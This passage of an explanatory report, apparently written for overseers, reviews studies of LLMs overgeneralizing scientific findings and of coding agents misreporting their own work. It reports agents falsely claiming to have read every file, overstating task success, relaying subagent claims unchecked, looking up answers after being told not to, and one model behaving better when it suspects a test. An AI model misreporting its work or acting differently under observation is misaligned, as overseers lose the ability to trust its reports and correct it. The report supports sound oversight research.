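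| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |

The most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one. In one example, a trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, which leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period.

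These rates apply to medical abstracts, whose authors write cautiously. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion, so the models had few narrower conclusions to generalize.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing research because summaries from its three versions did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is good evidence for Claude 2 and fair evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but weak evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained generalized conclusions twice as often as the abstracts (40% versus 20%), almost the same rate as ChatGPT-4.5 (41%), which the paper lists among the models that overgeneralized. The p-value was 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, so only the second meets the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Neither meets the stricter cutoff of 0.025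 that the paper's methods section sets for this analysis. An overseer choosing between the two models should treat them as equal on this test.

### What "73%" and "five times" mean

The study's best-known figure is that models overgeneralized in up to 73% of cases. That result comes from the worst model, LLaMA 3.3, with its worst prompt. Of the 100 abstracts, 20 were already generalized, and 93 of the model's summaries were. The difference is 73, so the model widened 73 of the 80 abstracts it could have widened.

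*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the announcement from Peters's employer, Utrecht University, turned this into a claim that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But the study measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate. The announcement's title also generalizes in the present tense from ten models, so people make this mistake too.

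The other well-known figure comes from a comparison with human writers. Experts had written short summaries of the 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors, and these were not significantly more general than the articles. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles. The paper and the announcement both describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalizations. The 4.85 behind this claim is a ratio of odds, though, and odds are different from rates:

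$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When a result is common, an odds ratio is much larger than a ratio of rates. For example, with the simple prompt, 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries were generalized, compared with 20% of the abstracts. The rate was about 4.5 times as high, but the odds were 32 times as high. If 30% of the human-written summaries contained a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply a rate of roughly 68% for the models, a little over twice as high. Calling the models "five times as likely" to generalize would therefore overstate the gap, though it would still be large.

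The figure also combines results from very different models. The odds were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo as for the human writers, and about 29 times as high for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude.

### Why asking for accuracy did not help

Across the models, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9. DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, as its rate fell from 31% to 24%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make errors more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this explanation.

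A more specific request may work better. In the clinical benchmark, an instruction to keep hedges reduced the number of flat assertions. Peters and Chin-Yee propose telling the model to report results in the past tense, though this wasn't one of their three prompts. They found that lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Many chat products don't let users change this setting.

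### Objections to the coding and the human comparison

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch accepts that the models changed the wording but doubts that every change was an error. He points out that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Researchers interpret their results in the discussion section, often more broadly, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation too. The coding can't distinguish an exaggeration from an inference that most scientists would accept.

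Some of the paper's examples support this objection. In one trial, patients who took aspirin after joint surgery had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots. Few doctors would dispute that, but the researchers counted it as an overgeneralization, in the same category as the far more misleading dulaglutide summary.

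Grawitch also objects to the comparison with human-written summaries, because Journal Watch is a particular kind of summary, written by experts for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this and note that a university press office might exaggerate more. Length may also matter, because a text counted as generalized if it contained even one broad claim. Longer summaries had more chances to contain one, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for length.

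These objections weaken the study as evidence that models mislead people about science, but not as evidence that models remove details. An inference may be reasonable, but an overseer who sees only "is more effective" can't judge whether it is. Peters makes a similar point in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, saying that generalization can seem harmless or even helpful until someone notices that it has changed the meaning.

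The 2025 rates may not hold for newer models. Grawitch ran the three prompts on the study's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. Grawitch says this was an informal test of one article, and larger retests on 2026 models are hard to find. Belem and colleagues found that newer models still often change how certain a finding sounds, but they did not measure scope. The current rate of overgeneralization is therefore unknown, and an overseer who relies on a particular model should check a sample of its digests.

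### How people and models read general statements

The harm from a generic depends partly on how readers understand it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it or read more. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

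Overall, participants thought generic statements applied more widely than past-tense ones (by 0.36 points) or hedged ones (by 0.30 points). But they found the past tense slightly more credible than the generic, so writers can report a study's findings in the past tense without sounding less convincing.

The groups also read the same generics differently. The table shows how far each group's average rating was above or below that of laypeople.

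| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist may write "statins reduce heart attacks" and expect readers to infer the limits, but laypeople infer fewer of them. When a finding was stated in the past tense, psychologists also lowered their ratings of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople did. A digest that changes "reduced" to "reduces" removes a signal that expert readers use.

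The researchers also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy to use. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the people. These ratings don't show what a model would write in an actual summary, and both models date from 2025. Still, the results give an overseer a reason not to rely on a model judge to notice a widened claim unless the judge is specifically told to look for one.

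### When the abstract already overstates the paper

Checking a digest against a paper's abstract assumes that the abstract represents the paper fairly. Models often have access only to abstracts, because the full papers are behind paywalls. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the main result was stated in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of about 14,000 full articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, covering fields such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the claim was about equally strong in all three sections.

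A digest could therefore match an abstract exactly and still overstate the paper. Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and did not check the ratings against human readers because the question was how a model would interpret the text. The study also didn't test whether digests written from abstracts are worded more confidently than digests written from full papers. Overseers still have reason to ask whether a digest was written from the abstract or the full paper.

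Abstracts in machine learning may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared papers from four major conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedging words in the abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. The average abstract has 177 words, so hedging words fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four.

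Jang and colleagues think the likely cause is that researchers now write with the help of models, which remove expressions of doubt. The timing fits, but Jang's team did not compare papers written with and without such help. Hedging was already becoming less common before ChatGPT. Yao and colleagues, cited by Thelwall, found a decline in *Science* articles between 1997 and 2021. Some of the newer papers may also have stronger results and need fewer hedges. Whatever the cause, a confident abstract is not enough to show that the evidence is strong, particularly in a field that overseers of AI systems often have to read about.

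### Checking for both errors and missing caveats

People also ask models for conclusions drawn from many studies, which can't be checked against a single abstract. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 268 questions from recent reviews by Cochrane, an organization that collects all the studies on a medical question and grades the evidence. They asked for a one-paragraph answer that described the limits of the evidence. They blocked access to the reviews because agents looked up the answers even when told not to.

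Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, explains that an answer can fail in two ways. It can contain incorrect claims, for example by overstating weak evidence, or it can be mostly true but omit caveats that matter to a decision. The researchers therefore split each answer and each Cochrane conclusion into single facts and had a model judge compare them in both directions:

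$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{facts in answer}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{contradicted facts}}{\text{facts in answer}}\right)$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{Cochrane facts that the answer covers}}{\text{facts in Cochrane's conclusion}}$$

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, and the Cochrane review supports seven and contradicts one. The answer's precision is the share of facts supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the answer covers three of the six facts in the review's conclusion, its recall is 0.5. The three missing facts might all be caveats, and precision alone would not show that. The instructions for judging recall also require the certainty to match, so "the drug reduces pain" does not cover "the drug may reduce pain".

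F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high. The best of the first eight systems scored 0.337, and a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411. Cochrane's own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers. In a sample of 20 agent logs, 18 contained mistakes in combining the evidence, such as overstating findings that were "very uncertain" or inventing effect sizes. Only six contained mistakes in finding or choosing sources. Better search would solve only part of the problem, and asking agents to describe the limits of the evidence wasn't enough.

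The researchers also tested three products that could access the Cochrane reviews. OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, covered about half of the facts in Cochrane's conclusions, and 50.8% of its answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The figures for Google's AI Overview and AI Mode were 56.3% and 59.0%.

These contradiction rates are less reliable than they look. Answers in the main test contained between about 16 and 54 facts on average, so even rare judging errors can affect many answers. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradictions, an answer with 30 facts and no real contradictions would still have a 45% chance of being flagged. The two medical experts who checked the judge agreed on only 69% of the precision labels, compared with 83% of the recall labels. The evidence that answers leave out important facts is therefore stronger than the evidence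 that half of them contradict the review. A low precision score also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because a true fact lowers the score if the Cochrane review doesn't mention it.

### Tests of deep-research reports

Deep-research agents search the web, read dozens of sources and write a long report with citations. Most tests of these reports do not directly measure how well they convey weak or conflicting evidence. *DRBench Pro* (2026) describes the usual criteria as comprehensiveness, factuality and citation quality, and itself focuses mainly on how much of a topic a report covers. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) evaluates its agent partly with DeepResearch Bench, a popular test that grades comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. A report could do well on all four and still present one small trial as settled science.

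*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes an agent that attaches a confidence level to the claims in its reports. It assigned higher confidence to claims backed by numerical data or well-defined scientific facts, which is reasonable, though a poor study can also produce a precise number. The researchers also used DeepResearch Bench, but none of its four grades measures whether the confidence levels are right.

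*CompareDR* (2026) comes closer to what an overseer needs. It instructs its judge to preserve "scales, qualifiers and experiment conditions" when checking a disputed fact, and to count evidence for only part of a claim as partial support. Under this rule, the trial of 124 nurses would only partly support the claim that "bright light reduces medication errors". The rule would not catch a report that cited this trial accurately but omitted two others that found no effect. Catching that omission requires a reference that includes the conflicting studies, as the Cochrane reviews do.

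### Five checks for a reader

Someone with a digest and access to the source can check the main points in this order. The examples use the claim "Bright light reduces medication errors."

1. **Population.** Find out who or what the researchers studied. Here it was 124 night-shift nurses at two hospitals, so the trial provides no direct evidence about day staff or doctors.
2. **Comparison.** Ask what the alternative was. Bright light did better than usual lighting, but nobody compared it with longer breaks or smaller workloads.
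3. **Effect size.** Look for a number and its range. The reduction was 9%, and anything from 1% to 17% would fit the data. The word "significant" is not a substitute, because a statistically significant effect can be tiny.
4. **Study design.** Check whether the design supports the verb. Random assignment is a good basis for "reduced", whereas a study that only observed people usually supports no more than "was associated with". In this trial, the nurses reported their own errors and knew which lighting they had, so they may have reported fewer errors because they expected the light to help.
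5. **Authors' stated limits.** Read the discussion section as well as the abstract, and look for what the authors say they could not show. If the digest covers several studies, look for any that disagree.

The abstract usually has enough information for the first three checks, which take a minute or two. The last two often require the full paper. A digest can include all of this in one sentence: "In a six-week trial of 124 night-shift nurses at two hospitals, those under bright light reported 9% fewer medication errors than those under usual lighting (range 1% to 17%), but the nurses knew which lighting they had."

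## Checking an AI agent's report on its own work

When an agent reports on its own work, the overseer relies on the agent under review. But such a report can be easier to check than a research digest, because a simple program can often determine from the trajectory whether the agent opened a file or ran a test.

### Why an agent might overstate its work

One hypothesis is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. Developers train agents by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing the attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader relies on the final report, a confident report on unfinished work can score as well as a report on finished work, and a report that admits the work is unfinished may score worse.

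*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes two ways training could lead agents to overclaim. Graders may have directly rewarded convincing reports. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so nothing in training separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would then appear only on long or tedious tasks, where finishing takes much more effort than claiming to have finished.

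There is some evidence for the hypothesis. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed partly to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a related case, in which a model that simulated the results of an agent's tools learned to add assurances of success to those results. Its scores from a model judge rose, but its simulations became no more accurate. These cases show that training can reward empty assurances. They don't show that this is the main cause of false reports by current agents, and Smyth and colleagues did not test it. Some false reports may be honest mistakes, for example when an agent loses track of which files it has opened.

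### A test with a checkable record

Smyth and colleagues avoided the question of intent by comparing what agents reported with what their trajectories showed. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench (September 2026), has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files to see what an incomplete review would miss.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
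|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
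| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The study tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own coding tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to claim success. Each proprietary model had room to take in all of a task's files at once.

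A program then worked out which files each agent had touched:

1. It collected the lines that appeared in only one of the task's files.
2. It searched for those lines in every tool result that the agent or its subagents (helpers that the agent starts) had received.
3. It counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines turned up.

This standard is very lenient. An agent meets it if a search returns one line of a 300-line file, though seeing only the file's name isn't enough. An agent that fails it has seen none of the text that distinguishes the file from the others.

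When an agent left files untouched, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) read its final message and saved report and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or falsely claimed to have read everything. The researchers counted the last two as misleading. They had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The judge was therefore consistent, but this doesn't show that a person would have agreed with it. Most of the inconsistent verdicts were over whether a report made a false claim or only left the gap out, which doesn't affect the total number of misleading runs.

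### How often the reports misled

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). The report was misleading in 622 of those runs (80.4%). The table shows the number of runs in each group. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which had 40.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted gap | Gap unmentioned | False claim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
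| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
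| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

The 80% figure describes only the incomplete runs. Of all 1,140 runs, 55% ended in a misleading report.

The false claims overstated the agents' reading by widely varying amounts. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files in full when it had touched only one. Claude Opus 5 was nearer the truth when it wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after touching 175. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so a confident claim didn't indicate how much an agent had left unread.

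The models misled readers in different ways. Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims, the fewest of any model, but did not mention the gap in its coverage in 54 runs. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned its coverage, but was wrong about it in 36 runs. Counting only false statements would rank Grok far ahead of the others, even though its incomplete reviews misled readers more often than Opus 5's did.

An agent can also fail to mention a gap in its work while making only true statements. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't display its contents, and the agent had never seen the text of 85 of the modules. A reader would probably assume that it had read all 221.

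These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. An agent that edits two files and describes the edit may be far more reliable.

### What a claim of full coverage is worth

An overseer doesn't know which runs were incomplete. The overseer sees a report that claims full coverage and has to decide whether to believe it. In this sample, 366 runs touched every file and 409 falsely claimed to have read everything. If every one of the 366 complete runs made the claim too, the share of such claims that were true would be:

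$$\frac{366}{366 + 409} \approx 47\%$$

The share is at most 47%, and would be lower if some complete runs didn't make the claim. It is also based on a generous standard, which counts a run as complete if it read one line of each file. Only 19.3% of runs, or about 220, read every unique line, so a claim to have read everything in full was true at most 35% of the time (220 / 629).

The likelihood ratio gives the same result in a form that carries over to other settings. An agent that touched every file makes the claim with a probability of at most 1, and an agent that did not makes it with a probability of 0.528 (409 / 774):

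$$LR \leq \frac{1}{0.528} \approx 1.9$$

An overseer who knew these results would put the chance of complete coverage at 32% before reading the report. The agent's claim of complete coverage raises that to 47% at most. On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, evidence with a likelihood ratio this small doesn't help to decide either way.

The figure varies by model, from zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never touched every file, to at most 69% for Grok-4.6. It also depends on how often agents finish the job. On a task that they complete nine times out of ten, the same sentence would nearly always be true, but mostly because of the high completion rate.

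### What the unread files contained

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects in their files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 reported that it had read the full source of the billing service, but it had touched 41 of the 100 files and found none of the four defects.

Part of the 1.8-fold difference may come from the mix of tasks, since agents finished some tasks more often than others and some defects were harder to spot. The agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, partly because many of them were doing the proof review, which had the hardest defects. But their readers knew that the review was incomplete. A more direct comparison also shows that reading mattered. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their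 tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Even agents that touched every file missed about a third of the defects. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent covered less than half of the lines. Other agents read a defect but didn't recognize it, an error that a log of opened files can't reveal. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off, some of its reports restated the faulty step in corrected form, certified the proof, and claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suspect that the model was reconstructing a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page.

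### Dividing the work among subagents

An obvious remedy for unread files is to have an agent share the reading with subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 more runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring delegation in half of the runs and prohibiting it in the rest.

| | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
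| Incomplete runs (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading runs (of 600) | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the reviews and reduced the total number of misleading reports by a third. It also made claims of full coverage more believable. By the same calculation as before, at most 55% of these claims were true without delegation and at most 81% were true with it.

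But when a delegated review was incomplete, the agent rarely admitted it, and admissions fell from 66 to 12. The main agent may not know what its subagents skipped, and errors can grow as accounts pass from one agent to another. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An overseer should therefore require delegation for a large review but still check what was covered in the logs, including the subagents' logs.

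### When selective reading makes sense

One could reasonably object that OverclaimBench penalizes agents for working efficiently, because nobody should read 519 documents to write a one-page brief. An experienced reviewer would start with the riskiest material and search the rest for known problems.

The scoring counts a file as touched if a search returns even one line from it, and it never counts a claim as false just because the agent read only part of a file. An agent that skips whole files can also avoid being scored as misleading by saying so. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read about 100 files in full, chosen by financial and security risk, and had searched the other 120 or so for four named problems. In a proof review, it called 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you." These disclosures take a sentence or two, and they let the overseer decide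 whether the remaining files need a second review.

The objection is stronger for the runs in which agents didn't mention the gap. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra left 25 of the 100 files unopened. It listed the areas it had reviewed and never claimed to have read every file, but the judge classified the run as misleading. The prompt had asked how the agent scoped its review, and a list of what it covered doesn't reveal what it skipped, though some readers would regard the list as a fair description of scope. Even if every silent omission were acceptable, agents still made false claims in more than half of the incomplete runs.

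### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use, which benchmarks can't show. They used SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. They sampled 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Excluding reports that were out of scope or unclear left 435. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had two or more.

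When the researchers could not settle a claim from the records, they left it unresolved but still counted the report in the total, so the true share could be higher. The sample is also biased because it contains only public projects and may be missing sessions whose work the developer threw away.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers separately analyzed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted the claims into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

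| Category | Share | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository | Which of the required results did a check confirm, and under what conditions? |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 | What does the original record show? |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent stated that a program prints no closing message in test mode, but the user had a test run that contained one | What rules out other explanations? |
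| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old one | Does the evidence belong to this version? |

These shares describe the errors that users noticed. A user soon discovers that a feature doesn't work, but may never find out that an agent skipped a file, so overstated success probably makes up a larger share of these errors than of all false claims.

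The agents had done much of the work they described in these reports. The one that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it had pushed its work somewhere other than where the user had asked. Passing tests are good evidence about the code they cover, but they can't show whether it was pushed to the right place.

Once a user challenged a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the averages. The times exclude whatever the user spent reading and testing between messages. They include work the agent would have done anyway, such as finishing the task, so they don't measure only the extra time caused by the false report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.9% of messages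 from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with software that still didn't work.

### Contradicted claims and claims that go too far

Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it, as when the agent reported 14 to-do items and a directory listing showed 10. They also count a claim as unfaithful if it is broader or more certain than the records support, even if nothing in them proves it false.

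In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. Nothing in the log contradicted this, but the test hadn't shown whether the plugin would start in the real program. It hung when the user tried it. Even if it had started, the assurance would have been unsupported when the agent gave it.

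In another case, an agent was investigating why an audio player made no sound. A delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio, but the agent stated as fact in its final report that the component "doesn't carry audio data". No test had isolated that component as the cause.

Only a contradicted claim is an overclaim in the strict sense, so the 37% figure covers more than overclaims and isn't comparable with the rates from OverclaimBench. A contradicted claim needs a correction. If a claim goes beyond the evidence, the overseer can either ask for the missing check or have the agent narrow the wording. The agent could have reported that the plugin started with a stand-in for the real program and that nobody had yet tried it with the real one. Withdrawing the claim would have hidden a test that did pass.

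### Comparing every claim with the trajectory

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, called FaithDetector, from the patterns they had found. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report along with the part of the trajectory that came before it. It works in three steps:

1. It picks out the claims in the report that the records could confirm or refute.
2. It compares each one with the records, looking for the four kinds of error.
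3. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant evidence and a reason.

The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 labeled claims from 409 of the sampled reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06%, and the baseline scored 80.42%.

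Macro-F1 makes both methods look better than they are at finding problems, because half of the score comes from recognizing faithful claims, which is easier. The published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |

The detector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and the simple request missed two in five. An overseer who pastes a log into a model and asks whether the report is honest is using something close to the simple request. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the four categories and how much from checking claims one by one. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

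In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this and the simple request did not. In another report, an agent said an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally does so and had run successfully, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. A few false alarms like this are acceptable when a person reviews the flags, but they would be a nuisance if a flag automatically blocked the work.

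### When the report matches the record but the work is poor

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then tested the results on cases the builders had not seen. The builders' own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on attempts to raise an agent's score. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, which is a reason to give admissions more credit than claims of success, although the numbers are small. Checking a report against the agent's records can't reveal a problem that the records don't contain.

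The finished agents were much worse than those figures suggest. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the practice cases available during development, but they averaged 9.9 on unseen cases. A builder that accurately reported its practice score would still have given the user an agent that hardly worked.

The delivered agents also misreported their work. In 13 of the 33 runs in which a builder extended an existing agent and delivered the result, the delivered agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One agent was supposed to produce five kinds of output, but it left four of them empty in every test and still reported the job complete.

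### What laboratories publish about their own models

AI companies now report on their models' false claims to have completed tasks in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives results from training and from simulated conversations. During training, a classifier flagged attempts in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared by all the compared models, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by the older Claude Opus 4.6, 0.16% to 0.30% by more recent models, and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1.

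These rates are hundreds of times lower than those in OverclaimBench, but the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and Anthropic counts them as a share of all training attempts, including those in which the model finished the work and had no failure to hide. The downward trend in these rates is more informative than their level.

In the simulated conversations, another model probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions, and a judge scored how Mythos 5.1 behaved. It falsely claimed to have completed or verified a task less often than earlier models did. It scored about the same as recent models on most other measures of misleading users, which include leaving out important facts and failing to disclose its own bad or lazy behavior. The model may have improved more at avoiding false statements than at volunteering what it didn't do.

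OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports larger improvements. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra on coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit misreporting. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests at the highest reasoning setting and without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behavior.

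OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor rate any misconduct from 0 to 4. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra. These flags cover many kinds of behavior, and OpenAI gives overclaiming success as a typical low-severity example. The low rating makes sense for a company whose main worry is agents that delete data or get around security controls. But a false claim of success can do more harm than the rating suggests when an overseer has only the report, because it removes the reason to check the work.

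Astra may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Remarks about possibly being tested appeared in its written reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found such remarks in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

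Smyth and colleagues did not test Astra or Fable 5.1, so it's unclear whether the improvements extend to long file reviews. OpenAI's earlier attempt to fix the problem is a reason for caution. After finding that o3 made false claims, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet their reports in OverclaimBench were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

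## Passing evidence through several summaries

When an agent reports on work that its subagents did, the overseer reads a summary of summaries. Long tasks add more layers. When an agent's conversation gets too long for its model to take in, tools such as Claude Code and Codex have the model summarize what it has done, drop most of the history and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. A finding might go through a subagent's report, two compactions, the main agent's closing report and a monitor's digest before a person sees it. At most of these steps, the writer has only the previous account to work from.

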